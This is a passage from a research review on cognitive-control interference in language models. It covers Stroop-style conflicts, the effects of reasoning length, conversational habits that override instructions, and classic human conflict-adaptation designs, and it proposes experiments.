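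The two models' results are also hard to explain by architecture alone. Both are transformers, but with 20 incongruent words, GPT-4o scored 22% and Claude scored 76%. Something other than the basic architecture, such as training, size or image processing, must have a large effect on where performance collapses. All transformers may still have a limit, but two models with very different limits are weak evidence that the limit is fixed.

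Models also differ on tasks other than colour naming. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories whose pairing either matches a stereotype or contradicts it. In the test on gender and careers, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less likely to sort a word correctly when the pairing contradicted the stereotype. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to zero for GPT-5. GPT-5 may have scored too near the maximum for a difference to show, but these results don't suggest that all models are equally prone to this interference.

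Patel expects that more training data would let language models handle longer Stroop lists, but would regard that as control specific to the task, whereas people have a general form that does not depend on heavy training. The claim that models lack this general control is hard to test, because a failure counts as evidence for it and a success after training counts as practice. A transfer experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train a model on long colour lists until it succeeds, then give it lists of rows such as "2222" and ask it to count the digits in each row, where the habitual answer is "two". If the model had learned only to handle colours, it should fail again as these lists get longer.

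The newest models in the study are GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers tested in September 2025 with a smaller sample. According to TechRadar, the paper reports only "slight" improvements over the earlier models. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are a poor guide to how current models perform.

A related limit persists in newer models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how many items models could count while also following a separate rule. With the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 64 items, 72% of its limit without the rule, and Gemini 3.7 Flash could count up to 226, 64% of its limit without the rule. A control prompt of matched length had little effect, so the second task was the main cause of the drop. But counting does not require a model to override a habit, so these results do not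 show how either model would do on a long Stroop list.

### Solving the task with code or reasoning

In its Thinking mode, GPT-5 can solve the Stroop task perfectly by writing and running a program. Patel considers this an evasion, like a person blurring their vision so they can't read the words, and takes the same view of step-by-step reasoning.

The objection is persuasive for code. A program that measures pixel colour never processes the word's meaning, so its accuracy is no evidence about how the model handles the conflict.

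This argument is less persuasive for models that reason in words. They still have to get each colour from the image while the conflicting word is present, though they may do better because they take the items one at a time and restate the instruction. A person who silently repeats "ink, not word" is also using a strategy, but most people would still call that control.

Whether to allow code and extended reasoning depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who needs to know whether a chatbot will label a chart correctly should let it use whatever tools it will have in practice. A researcher who wants to measure interference without deliberate strategies should disable both code and extended reasoning where possible. Both should report the settings with their results, since some of the models Patel and colleagues tested used code only some of the time.

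### Two conflicts in one item

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about architecture. They tested 47 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on seven kinds of conflict. The open models had 1 to 110 billion parameters.

Four of the seven categories are the Stroop task, the flanker task and a "squared" version of each. The other three use more realistic images:

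- In Stroop-Object, a label contradicts the object in the picture, such as the word "skateboard" on a tennis racket.
- In Stroop-Attribute, it contradicts a property such as shape or mood.
- The last category sets an image against general knowledge, for example by showing a giraffe in the ocean and asking for its natural habitat.

The paper lists 4,410 tasks in the benchmark. This total appears to exclude the 2,732 tasks in the four classic categories, since the three realistic categories alone add up to 4,410.

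A squared task adds a second conflict. In the version Luo (2025) describes, the model sees a coloured word and chooses the option whose meaning matches the first word's ink colour. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, and the options are "blue" in red ink and "red" in blue ink, the correct choice is "blue". The model has to ignore the meaning of the first word and the ink colours of the options.

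| Average across models | One conflict | Squared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent accuracy | 85.2% | 63.4% |
| Incongruent accuracy | 56.7% | 29.7% |
| Congruency effect in accuracy | 28.5 points | 33.7 points |
| Congruency effect in log-odds | 1.48 | 1.41 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the congruency effect grows in the squared tasks. The effect is larger in percentage points but slightly smaller in log-odds (calculated here from the average accuracies). The squared tasks are clearly harder, since accuracy is much lower even on congruent items, but whether they also produce more interference depends on the scale.

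### Larger models

In the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, small models had large congruency effects, while the largest ones did about equally well on congruent and incongruent items. In the squared tasks, small models performed at chance on both types of item. Larger models scored above chance on congruent items but below chance on incongruent ones.

Wang and colleagues compare this with experiments that force people to respond at a set moment. In the first 200 milliseconds or so, people can only guess. For roughly the next 200, they tend to give the habitual answer, so their accuracy on incongruent items falls below chance. After that, accuracy recovers. The researchers suggest that a model's parameter count plays a similar role to processing time in people, and that the larger models are at the middle stage in the squared tasks.

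"Computation" in the paper's title therefore refers to the number of parameters, not to reasoning before an answer. Larger models do more computation per token, but they have usually had more or better training as well. The human curve also shows how responses change with time, while the model comparison is between different models, so it can't show that one model would go through the same stages if given more computation.

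Below-chance accuracy shows that the larger models were not guessing, but not that they understood the rule and failed to apply it. A model that matched words with words, instead of ink with words, would get every congruent item right and every incongruent item wrong. This is a natural way to misunderstand a matching task, and small models may be unable to even match words with words. Wei and colleagues' explanation of U-shaped results has the same first two stages, but in the squared tasks even the largest models did not fully recover.

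Wang and colleagues argue that control can emerge from ordinary training as models grow, since none of the models has a dedicated control module. The results on the simpler tasks support the claim that larger models handle conflict better, as do those of *CogBattery*, in which models with at least 27 billion parameters repeated the conflicting word much less often than smaller ones. But we cannot tell from better scores whether large models have developed a control mechanism or have become better at recognising colours, which would also reduce errors.

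The paper also contains evidence against relying on size alone. In Stroop-Object, the models either read the label or named the object in the same image. They averaged 82.0% for labels and 72.1% for objects, and 35 of the 47 showed a strong preference for text. Because this preference appeared in models of all sizes, the researchers suggest that removing it will take changes in architecture or training.

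### One model under nine wordings

The wording of the prompt can change the difficulty of a Stroop task as much as a longer list does. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed each of ten colour words in each of ten ink colours, which gave 10 congruent images and 90 incongruent ones. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024, scored between 24% and 97% depending on how the researchers asked for the colour.

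| Central part of the instruction | Ink colour named (%) |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97 |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image" | 88 |
| "Return only the ink color shown in the image" | 83 |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58 |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45 |
| "State the ink color of the letters" | 37 |
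| "Ink color only" | 24 |

The two wordings missing from the table scored 48% and 31%. The percentages seem to include the ten congruent images, because a score out of 90 could not produce most of these values. If the model got all ten right, its accuracy on the incongruent images ranged from about 16% to 97%.

Teker and colleagues attribute the higher scores to clearer and more specific instructions, but that explains only part of the pattern. "State the ink color of the letters" is no vaguer than "Return only the ink color shown in the image", yet it produced a score less than half as high. In a separate comparison, accuracy on incongruent images was 31.1% when the instruction told the model to ignore the written word and 60.0% with a shorter instruction that did not mention the word. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word draws attention to it, but the two instructions also differ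 in length and other details.

This range shows that the model could usually name the colours, and that a single low score would have badly underestimated its ability. An experiment on list length should therefore use several wordings at every length. The range does not describe differences between models.

Teker and colleagues also tested six generative models, including Qwen2-VL, with the question "What color is the word in this image?" LLaVA named only the ink colour on 54.4% of incongruent images, InstructBLIP on 28.9%, and Kosmos-2 on none. However, the question was deliberately ambiguous, so naming the colour that the word refers to is not clearly a failure to follow instructions.

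The other two models in the study, CLIP and SigLIP-2, score how well captions match an image instead of writing answers. On incongruent images, CLIP gave the correct caption the highest score 97.8% of the time when the captions described the word, but only 20.0% of the time when they described the ink. For SigLIP-2, the figures were 100% and 5.6%. These results show a strong preference for text in components that resemble the visual part of many chatbots. Neither model takes instructions in the usual sense, so the results measure habit more than control.

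Results from CLIP also suggest a problem with using meaningless strings as controls. When scrambled words such as "GRIV" replaced the colour words, CLIP chose the right ink about 78% of the time. Part of this improvement may have come from the string not being an available answer, rather than from its lack of meaning. When the researchers showed CLIP the invented word "zarp" and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours, CLIP chose it every time. The same could be true of Patel and colleagues' Xs, since "XXXX" is not a plausible colour.

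*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) makes the task harder by placing the question inside the image, next to the conflicting word, because models had been steadily improving on standard colour tests. This is a reasonable way to avoid a ceiling effect, but the model now has to find and read the question as well as follow it. Testing neutral words with the question still in the image would show how many of the errors come from having to find and read the question.

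### Longer reasoning

Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning improves accuracy by running the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with different reasoning budgets. They could turn reasoning off for Claude, but could only set it to low, medium or high for the OpenAI models.

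| Task | o3 and o4-mini with more reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4 with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Improved | Got worse when reasoning was on, then stayed level |
| Redefine | Little change | Improved |
| Resisting Correction | Improved | Improved |

Reasoning mostly helped or made little difference, so the tasks that had been difficult for larger models were not generally difficult for models that reasoned longer. Claude's result on Memo Trap is the exception. Longer reasoning may have led it to treat the word "quote" as a request for the real quotation. The simplest way to check would be to read the reasoning on the items where Claude changed its answer.

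Gema and colleagues then wrote new tasks on which longer reasoning often lowered accuracy. One task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", gives up to five irrelevant details, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. o3's accuracy was much more stable.

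In one example, the model was told that it had a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they were imported, and was asked to "calculate" the number of games. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered the right answer several times but finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. In its reasoning, it treated the word "calculate" as a hint that the figures must matter.

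The errors depended on the kind of distractor as well as the amount of reasoning. Irrelevant remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. When the researchers phrased the question like a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractors. They suggest that o3 associates familiar paradoxes with difficult problems, and that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise. If so, the distractors weakened the habit that caused the errors.

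The measured effect of longer reasoning also depends on how the length is varied. In one set of experiments, Gema and colleagues requested a specific reasoning budget. In another, they collected five answers to each question without specifying a length and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest, but it did not show this decline when the researchers set the budget. The longest answers may be long because the model had already become confused. Setting the budget is therefore the better test of what additional reasoning does, even though models follow it only loosely.

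*The Carwash Test, Part II*, an informal test of newer models by the blogger chorrocks, found that GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking to a car wash 100 feet away when their thinking mode was off. Walking such a short distance is usually sensible, but the car has to be there to be washed. With thinking on, every model except GPT-5.4 passed. The test consisted of 51 runs on one problem, and the four wrong answers were identical word for word, so they should not count as four independent failures.

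Neither the prize tasks nor the car wash problem has neutral items, so an improvement with reasoning could come from less interference or from a better understanding of the request. Running neutral items at every reasoning setting would distinguish these two explanations.

When a model reasons before answering, the log-probability margin at the final answer mainly measures whether the model repeats its own conclusion. Once the reasoning has stated that the answer is "heavy", the model will usually assign "heavy" a probability close to 1, however strongly the habit competed earlier. The experimenter should therefore measure the conflict by the margin with reasoning off, and measure how much reasoning helps by accuracy over repeated runs.

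## When the habit is formed within the conversation

In a long Stroop list, a model's own earlier answers can create a context habit. Such a habit can compete with an instruction even when training favours neither answer.

This also happens in ordinary use. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that models working through a multi-step task tend to imitate their own earlier responses, as if these were examples to copy. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that a model's final answer in a conversation usually stays close to its previous one, even when that answer was wrong.

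Context habits need their own test design because the experimenter can create them. Training determines how likely a model is to give the usual ending of a proverb, and the experimenter can only measure that likelihood. The experimenter creates a context habit by writing the earlier turns of the conversation, and can show a pattern once, ten times or fifty times. Plotting how often each model follows the instruction against the number of repetitions gives a dose-response curve.

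### The shape of the curve

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a character answering yes-or-no questions. The model's own answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. In simplified form, their equation for this S-shaped curve is:

Log-odds of the pattern = starting log-odds + *k* × *N*^(1 − α)

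*N* is the number of examples, *k* is the weight of the evidence, and α lies between 0 and 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. Predictions from the full equation correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data.

Their prompts contained no opposing instruction, but an instruction would presumably lower the starting log-odds. In a hypothetical example, let *k* be 2 and α be 0.5. If the instruction sets the starting log-odds to −4, the model switches to the pattern at *N* = 4. An instruction twice as strong sets them to −8, and the model switches at *N* = 16. So if one model follows an instruction for four times as many repetitions as another, the instruction does not necessarily have four times the weight in that model.

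### Thirteen models and up to fifty repetitions

Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured such curves with an opposing instruction in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. In the simplest case, the user asks for "USA" as the answer to every question, but the assistant's next *N* answers, all prewritten by the researchers, are "EU". The model then answers one more question freely. They tested 12 values of *N* from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions for each.

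Five of the 13 main conditions use a fixed answer like "USA". The other eight require a full response, such as translating each question into Russian after the assistant has translated the earlier ones into French. The switching point in the table is the lowest tested *N* at which a model followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed answers: instruction followed (%) | Switching point | Full responses: instruction followed (%) | Switching point |
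|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | None up to 50 | 70 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 50 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 | 62 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 2 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
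| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |

Each percentage is an average over all 12 values of *N*, weighted equally. Half of those values are 8 or lower, so the averages mostly reflect short patterns.

Standard benchmarks did not predict these results well. With fixed answers, the rates did not correlate significantly with scores on either GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or IFBench, a test of following instructions. With full responses, the correlations were 0.35 for GPQA (p = 0.24) and 0.55 for IFBench (p = 0.052). With only thirteen models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so a moderate relation can't be ruled out. Greater size did not guarantee resistance, since the larger Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the smaller one with fixed answers and clearly worse with full responses.

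Post-training made a bigger difference, at least in OLMo, whose developers have released versions from several stages. After one contrary answer, the version trained only on example responses followed fixed-answer instructions 43% of the time. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses raised this to 85%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise it further. All three versions had fallen to 0% by *N* = 16.

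Four of the fixed-answer conditions also involve a trained habit. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to write "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time when the pattern was the opposite statement. When the researchers swapped the instruction and the pattern, it followed the instruction only 6% of the time. The paper's averages imply a rate of about 60% for "USA" against "EU", where training presumably favours neither answer. The overall switching point of 16 therefore combines very different curves. To measure a context habit alone, an experimenter should use answers like "USA" and "EU".

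Most models resisted longer when they had to write full responses. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to the variety of the responses, and tested this explanation on three models in further conditions. GPT-5.2 followed the "USA" instruction 10% of the time and an instruction to classify each question in one word 17% of the time. When it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals or geography, it followed the instruction 79% or 94% of the time, depending on the topic. Gemma-3 27B showed a similar but smaller difference. Variety did not help Llama 3.3, which followed the "USA" instruction 99% of the time but the instructions to write varied sentences only 51% and 73% of the time.

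### What else changes with each repetition

Each added repetition also moves the instruction further back in the conversation. A model might follow the instruction less because of that distance, regardless of what the answers in between contain.

The repetitions are also evidence about what the user wants. In one published example, Hermes-4 was instructed to translate into Russian, but the instruction was followed by 43 translations into French. Its written reasoning ended with the conclusion that the instruction had probably been a mistake. That is a sensible guess about a user who has accepted 43 French answers without complaint, so calling it a failure of control would be odd. In another example, the same model's reasoning arrived at "USA", but the model then wrote "EU", which looks much more like a habit.

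If models were drawing conclusions about the user, an explanation of the earlier answers should help. Camassa and Shiller told six models that the earlier answers were hardcoded and that the instruction still applied. Five of the six followed the "USA" instruction more often, by 4 to 40 percentage points. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, and with only 15 trials at each value of *N*, the average gain of 8 points is very uncertain. Reasoning had a clearer effect with fixed answers, raising Hermes-4 from 2% to 68% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 64%. (The paper gives GPT-5.2's rate without reasoning as 17% in this comparison but 10% in the main one.)

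Another possible cause is simpler than habit or inference. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that any token, even a random one, becomes more likely once it has appeared in the prompt, and called this contextual entrainment. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same for whole sentences, including false ones, though entrainment was weaker in larger models. By the end of a "USA" conversation, "EU" has appeared up to 50 times and "USA" perhaps once. Mentioning "EU" equally often in the user's questions would show how much of the effect depends on "EU" being the answer.

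The experiment also has no condition with *N* = 0. Four models were already at or below 50% after a single contrary fixed answer, and we cannot tell how reliably they would have followed the instruction without that answer.

### A single sentence after a redefinition

The contrary evidence can be a single sentence that uses a word in a particular way, rather than a series of answers, as in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. The study tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, the model is told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then completes "The cat chased the tiny gray". The redefinition raised the average probability of the instructed answer ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual answer ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

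The researchers then put one sentence between the redefinition and the text to complete. The examples below are adapted so that they all use the same redefinition.

| Sentence after the redefinition | Relation to the redefinition | Effect on the preference for "letter" |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | Uses "letter" for a mouse, as instructed | Almost none |
| "He posted the letter" | Uses "letter" in its usual sense | Weaker |
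| "The mouse eats crumbs" | Uses "mouse" in its usual sense | Reversed |
| "He posted the mouse" | Uses "mouse" for a letter, the opposite mapping | Reversed |

The study interprets this as the model weighing the instruction against the meaning each sentence implies. But both sentences that reversed the preference contain "mouse", and both sentences that failed to reverse it contain "letter". A model that favoured whichever word it had seen last would produce the same split. Recency alone would not explain why "He posted the letter" weakened the preference while "The letter eats crumbs" left it unchanged, so meaning probably has some influence too.

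The sentences had little effect without a redefinition, but this does not rule out the simpler explanation, because the study measured changes in probability and "letter" started near zero. Even a tenfold increase from 0.01% would be too small to see on that scale. Log-probabilities would show such an increase. A sentence such as "The word 'mouse' has five letters" would test the effect of mentioning a word without implying a new meaning for it.

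The instruction is also less clear than "always answer USA". It specifies how to interpret "letter" but not what to call a mouse, so someone following it could still reasonably write that the cat chased a mouse.

### Repeated words at different distances

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) studied how quickly a context habit fades, which is a separate question from how many repetitions it takes to form. They used repetition priming, the improvement in people's responses to a word they have recently seen. They tested 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, seven base and eight instruction-tuned.

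The models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances, and the earlier words and answers stayed in the prompt. The score is how much the log-probability margin of the correct answer changed from the noun's first appearance to its fourth. Forty people did the same task with ten of the nouns.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | People |
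|---|---|---|---|
| Change by the fourth appearance | Margin up by 5.04 to 6.89 | From down 4.14 to up 3.80 | 648 to 539 ms |
| More words in between | No detectable effect | Lower margins in most models | Less speeding up |
| Earlier answers replaced by dots | Margin up by 0.70 on average | Down by 2.36 on average | Not tested |

Repetition made two of the instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, perform worse. In a second experiment, in which the models completed sentences with 21 repeated words, all 15 models improved. The base models improved more, and only the instruction-tuned models improved less at greater distances. In a matching experiment with 38 people, the share who produced the target word rose from 11.2% without prior exposure to 41.7% after three exposures, and this gain also shrank with distance.

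Ren and Wang then disabled attention heads, the units of a transformer that each perform a separate attention operation. They chose the ten heads whose attention to earlier appearances of a word best predicted the gain. Disabling them cut the gain from 6.89 to 2.62 in the Llama 3 base model, while disabling ten random heads left it at 6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, the gain fell only from 2.05 to 1.97. The base model relies on those heads. The result for the tuned version is less informative, because attention to earlier appearances hardly predicted its gains, so the ten chosen heads may have been the wrong ones.

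Ren and Wang call processing automatic in base models and controlled in instruction-tuned models, following a 1977 theory by Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider. The results do not justify those labels. A simple memory trace that weakens would produce the fading with distance without any control. Only about 15% of the gain in base models remained when dots replaced the earlier answers, so much of the gain may come from copying "living" or "nonliving" from the last time the word appeared.

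More fundamentally, the main task never sets the habit against the correct answer. The earlier answers are correct, so copying them gives the same result as classifying the word, as on a congruent item. The best evidence for Ren and Wang's view comes from a variant in which the labels "A" and "B" swapped meanings partway through. Three of the seven base models, but none of the instruction-tuned models, still did better on words they had seen before, which copying the old label can't explain. However, Ren and Wang acknowledge that instruction-tuned models may just have learned to avoid repetition.

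The terms "distance-insensitive" and "distance-sensitive" would describe the two profiles without implying a mechanism. An experimenter could test for control by making some of the earlier answers wrong, telling the model to ignore them, and checking whether the instruction reduces their influence.

### Switching tasks

A context habit can also carry over from one task to another. People are slower and less accurate just after switching tasks than when repeating one, a difference called the switch cost. According to *The Role of Task-Related Learned Representations in Explaining Asymmetries in Task Switching*, this cost remains even when people have practised both tasks and have time to prepare. It is usually larger when people switch to the easier task, such as from colour naming to reading in the Stroop task. A common explanation, also adopted in *The Random Soldier Kinematogram*, is that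 people suppress the easier task while doing the harder one, and the suppression lingers.

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) looked for something similar in four models that are now well out of date. Each conversation began with six correctly answered questions from one task and ended with a question from another. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on abstract algebra questions, compared with asking them without earlier turns.

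| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +32.9 |
| News summaries | −10.4 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −22.6 |
| Film reviews | +1.8 | −9.2 | −13.1 | +12.2 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 | −7.6 | −12.3 | −8.5 |

Switching often lowered accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy rose after film reviews, and several of the figures vary widely between runs. In human studies, the switch cost compares switching tasks with repeating one, which here means comparing the lower rows with the first. Measured this way, Mistral's switch cost after news summaries is much larger. But the algebra turns also serve as worked examples, so part of the difference comes from their help with algebra rather than from the switch.

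In the other direction, switching from algebra to judging film reviews lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.3% and changed the other models' accuracy by less than 2%. The larger losses came on the presumably harder task, which is the opposite of the usual result in humans. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the same number of extra errors is a larger percentage change when accuracy starts low. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) found that models with downloadable weights still tend to stick to the old topic when a user changes the subject, while closed models do better.

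### Pattern copying during training

A model's tendency to copy patterns can also change abruptly during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, tested OLMo3 checkpoints from the first stage of training. One prompt contains 32 simple arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that breaks the sequence, such as 68 − 62. A model that does the arithmetic answers 6, and one that continues the sequence answers 33. In interference-task terms, the first 32 problems are congruent items and the last is incongruent.

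After training on 2.17 trillion tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 81% of these final sums correctly. Its accuracy was 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable throughout, and one more training step hardly changed the model's answers on these tests, so neither general instability nor chance fluctuation between steps explains the swings. The 7-billion-parameter model copied patterns more consistently.

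Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for copying and for doing the task compete for limited capacity, and that which one prevails depends on recent training data. In a small trial, they could push the model towards either behaviour by choosing its training data. However, the shifts between behaviours often happened at different times on different tests, so a version of the model that copied on one test might do the task on another. Presenting the same 32 sums in random order would make a good neutral condition, since it removes the sequence and keeps everything else.

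These results come from a model without instruction tuning, and the prompt contains no explicit instruction. They still suggest that a switching point may not be a lasting property of a model, because a slightly earlier or later version might behave quite differently.

### A minimal experiment

An experiment on habits formed within a conversation should independently vary the number of repetitions, their distance from the final question and the position of the instruction. Any filler turns must comply with the instruction, or they will be evidence that it no longer applies. An instruction that covers only some questions solves this problem, because normal answers to the other questions comply with it. An example is "If a question ends with an asterisk, reply only with the word 'lamp'. Answer other questions normally."

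Each conversation has 40 turns written by the experimenter, followed by a question marked with an asterisk. In the conflict condition, the assistant answers the earlier marked questions with "coin". In the neutral condition, it answers each of them with a different unrelated word. The remaining turns are ordinary questions and answers.

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Earlier marked questions | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 |
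| Ordinary turns between the last of these and the final question | 0, 2 or 8 |
| Position of the rule | Start of the first message or of the last |

This makes 74 prompts for each pair of words. Using 50 pairs, and repeating the prompts with the two words' roles swapped, gives 7,400 prompts in total. The score is the log-probability of "lamp" minus that of "coin", or accuracy over repeated runs if log-probabilities are unavailable.

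Interference at each dose is the neutral margin minus the conflict margin. The rule is equally far away in both conditions, and the assistant has broken it equally often, so neither can explain the difference. A second neutral version, in which the marked questions mention "coin", would show how much of the interference comes from the word appearing in the prompt. Prompts with no earlier marked questions test competence, and comparing the two positions of the rule in them shows the effect of distance alone.

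The rule should be worded the same way each time and always appear in the same message as a question. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 models and found that they followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. The experimenter also should not ask about the rule during the test, because such questions can change how often a model follows instructions. When Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict their next answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of following fixed-answer instructions fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%.

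Putting the rule in the last message matters most for interpreting the results. The earlier answers came before the rule, so they can't be evidence that the user has abandoned it. If "coin" still interferes when the rule comes last, and interferes more after 32 repetitions than after 2, habit is a much better explanation than the model guessing what the user wants.

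## Conflict adaptation in people and the designs that isolate it

Earlier items can strengthen a habit, as the prewritten "EU" answers did in Camassa and Shiller's experiment. In people, an item on which habit and instruction disagree can also have the opposite effect, often making the habit interfere less with the next response. Many psychologists attribute this to conflict adaptation, an adjustment of control after conflict. Others argue that simpler kinds of memory and learning produce the same response times. This dispute has led to experimental designs that anyone looking for conflict adaptation in a language model will also need.

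### The congruency sequence effect

Gratton, Coles and Donchin (1992), in *Optimizing the Use of Information*, reported four experiments with the flanker task. The outer letters interfered less after an incongruent item than after a congruent one, a pattern called the congruency sequence effect.

To measure conflict adaptation, researchers sort the items into four cells, according to whether the previous item and the current one were congruent. By convention, a lowercase letter stands for the previous item and a capital for the current one. The response times below are invented.

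| | Current item congruent | Current item incongruent | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous item congruent | cC: 500 ms | cI: 590 ms | 90 ms |
| Previous item incongruent | iC: 515 ms | iI: 570 ms | 55 ms |

Congruency sequence effect = (cI − cC) − (iI − iC) = 90 − 55 = 35 ms

For accuracy or log-probability margins, where higher is better, each subtraction in brackets runs the other way.

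People may slow down in general after a difficult item, so comparing only the two incongruent cells could hide adaptation. If every response after an incongruent item took 30 milliseconds longer, iI would rise to 600 and exceed cI. The formula would still give 35, because iC would rise by the same amount.

In the table, an incongruent item speeds up the next response if the next item is incongruent and slows it if the next item is congruent. Gratton and colleagues found this pattern too. With this pattern, the effect stays positive on any scale that preserves the order of the response times. With the extra 30 milliseconds of slowing, both kinds of response take longer after an incongruent item, and the result depends on the scale.

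*Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect* (Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average congruency effect of 54 milliseconds and an average sequence effect of 29 milliseconds across 203 experiments. These averages correspond to a congruency effect of roughly 69 milliseconds after congruent items and 40 milliseconds after incongruent ones.

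### How conflict could raise control

Gratton and colleagues attributed their result to expectation. In their account, people can respond based on an early phase of vision that takes in the whole row, or wait for a later phase that focuses on the middle letter. Someone who has just seen an incongruent row expects another and so relies more on the later phase.

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed a mechanism that needs no expectation. In the network of Cohen and colleagues, the experimenter chose how strongly to activate the unit for colour naming. Botvinick and colleagues wanted to explain how a system could set that level for itself, and added a feedback loop to existing networks. For the flanker task, it works like this:

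1. The row SSHSS appears. The central H activates one response and the outer letters activate the other.
2. A monitoring unit measures conflict, in essence by multiplying the activations of the two responses. With invented activations of 0.8 and 0.1, the product is only 0.08. With 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.30.
3. High conflict raises the level of control for the next item, and low conflict lowers it.
4. More control means more attention to the centre of the next row, so the outer letters have less influence.

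The equation for the third step is:

*C*(*t* + 1) = λ*C*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(α*E*(*t*) + β)

*C* is the level of control, *E* is the conflict on item *t*, and α and β convert conflict into units of control. The value of λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous level carries over.

In the flanker simulation, λ is 0.5, and the network divides three units of attention among the left, centre and right of the row. The centre receives *C*, and each side receives half of what remains. If *C* is 1.5, each side receives 0.75. If an incongruent row then produces enough conflict for α*E* + β to equal 2.5, *C* rises to 2.0 and each side receives 0.5 on the next item. If that item is congruent and α*E* + β equals 1.3, *C* falls to 1.65.

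With less attention at the sides, the network responds faster to incongruent rows and slower to congruent ones, where the outer letters would have helped. The simulation reproduced the pattern Gratton and colleagues found. This shows that such a loop is enough to produce the pattern, but not that people have one. The theory also leaves open whether control strengthens the relevant information or weakens the distraction. *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (Ritz, Leng and Shenhav, 2021) describes an experiment in which people mainly weakened the distraction after conflict.

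### Lists with frequent conflict

The congruency effect is also smaller in lists where most items are incongruent, a pattern called the proportion-congruency effect. A mostly congruent list typically contains 67% to 80% congruent items, and a mostly incongruent list reverses the ratio (Treittinger, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The asymmetric list shift effect*).

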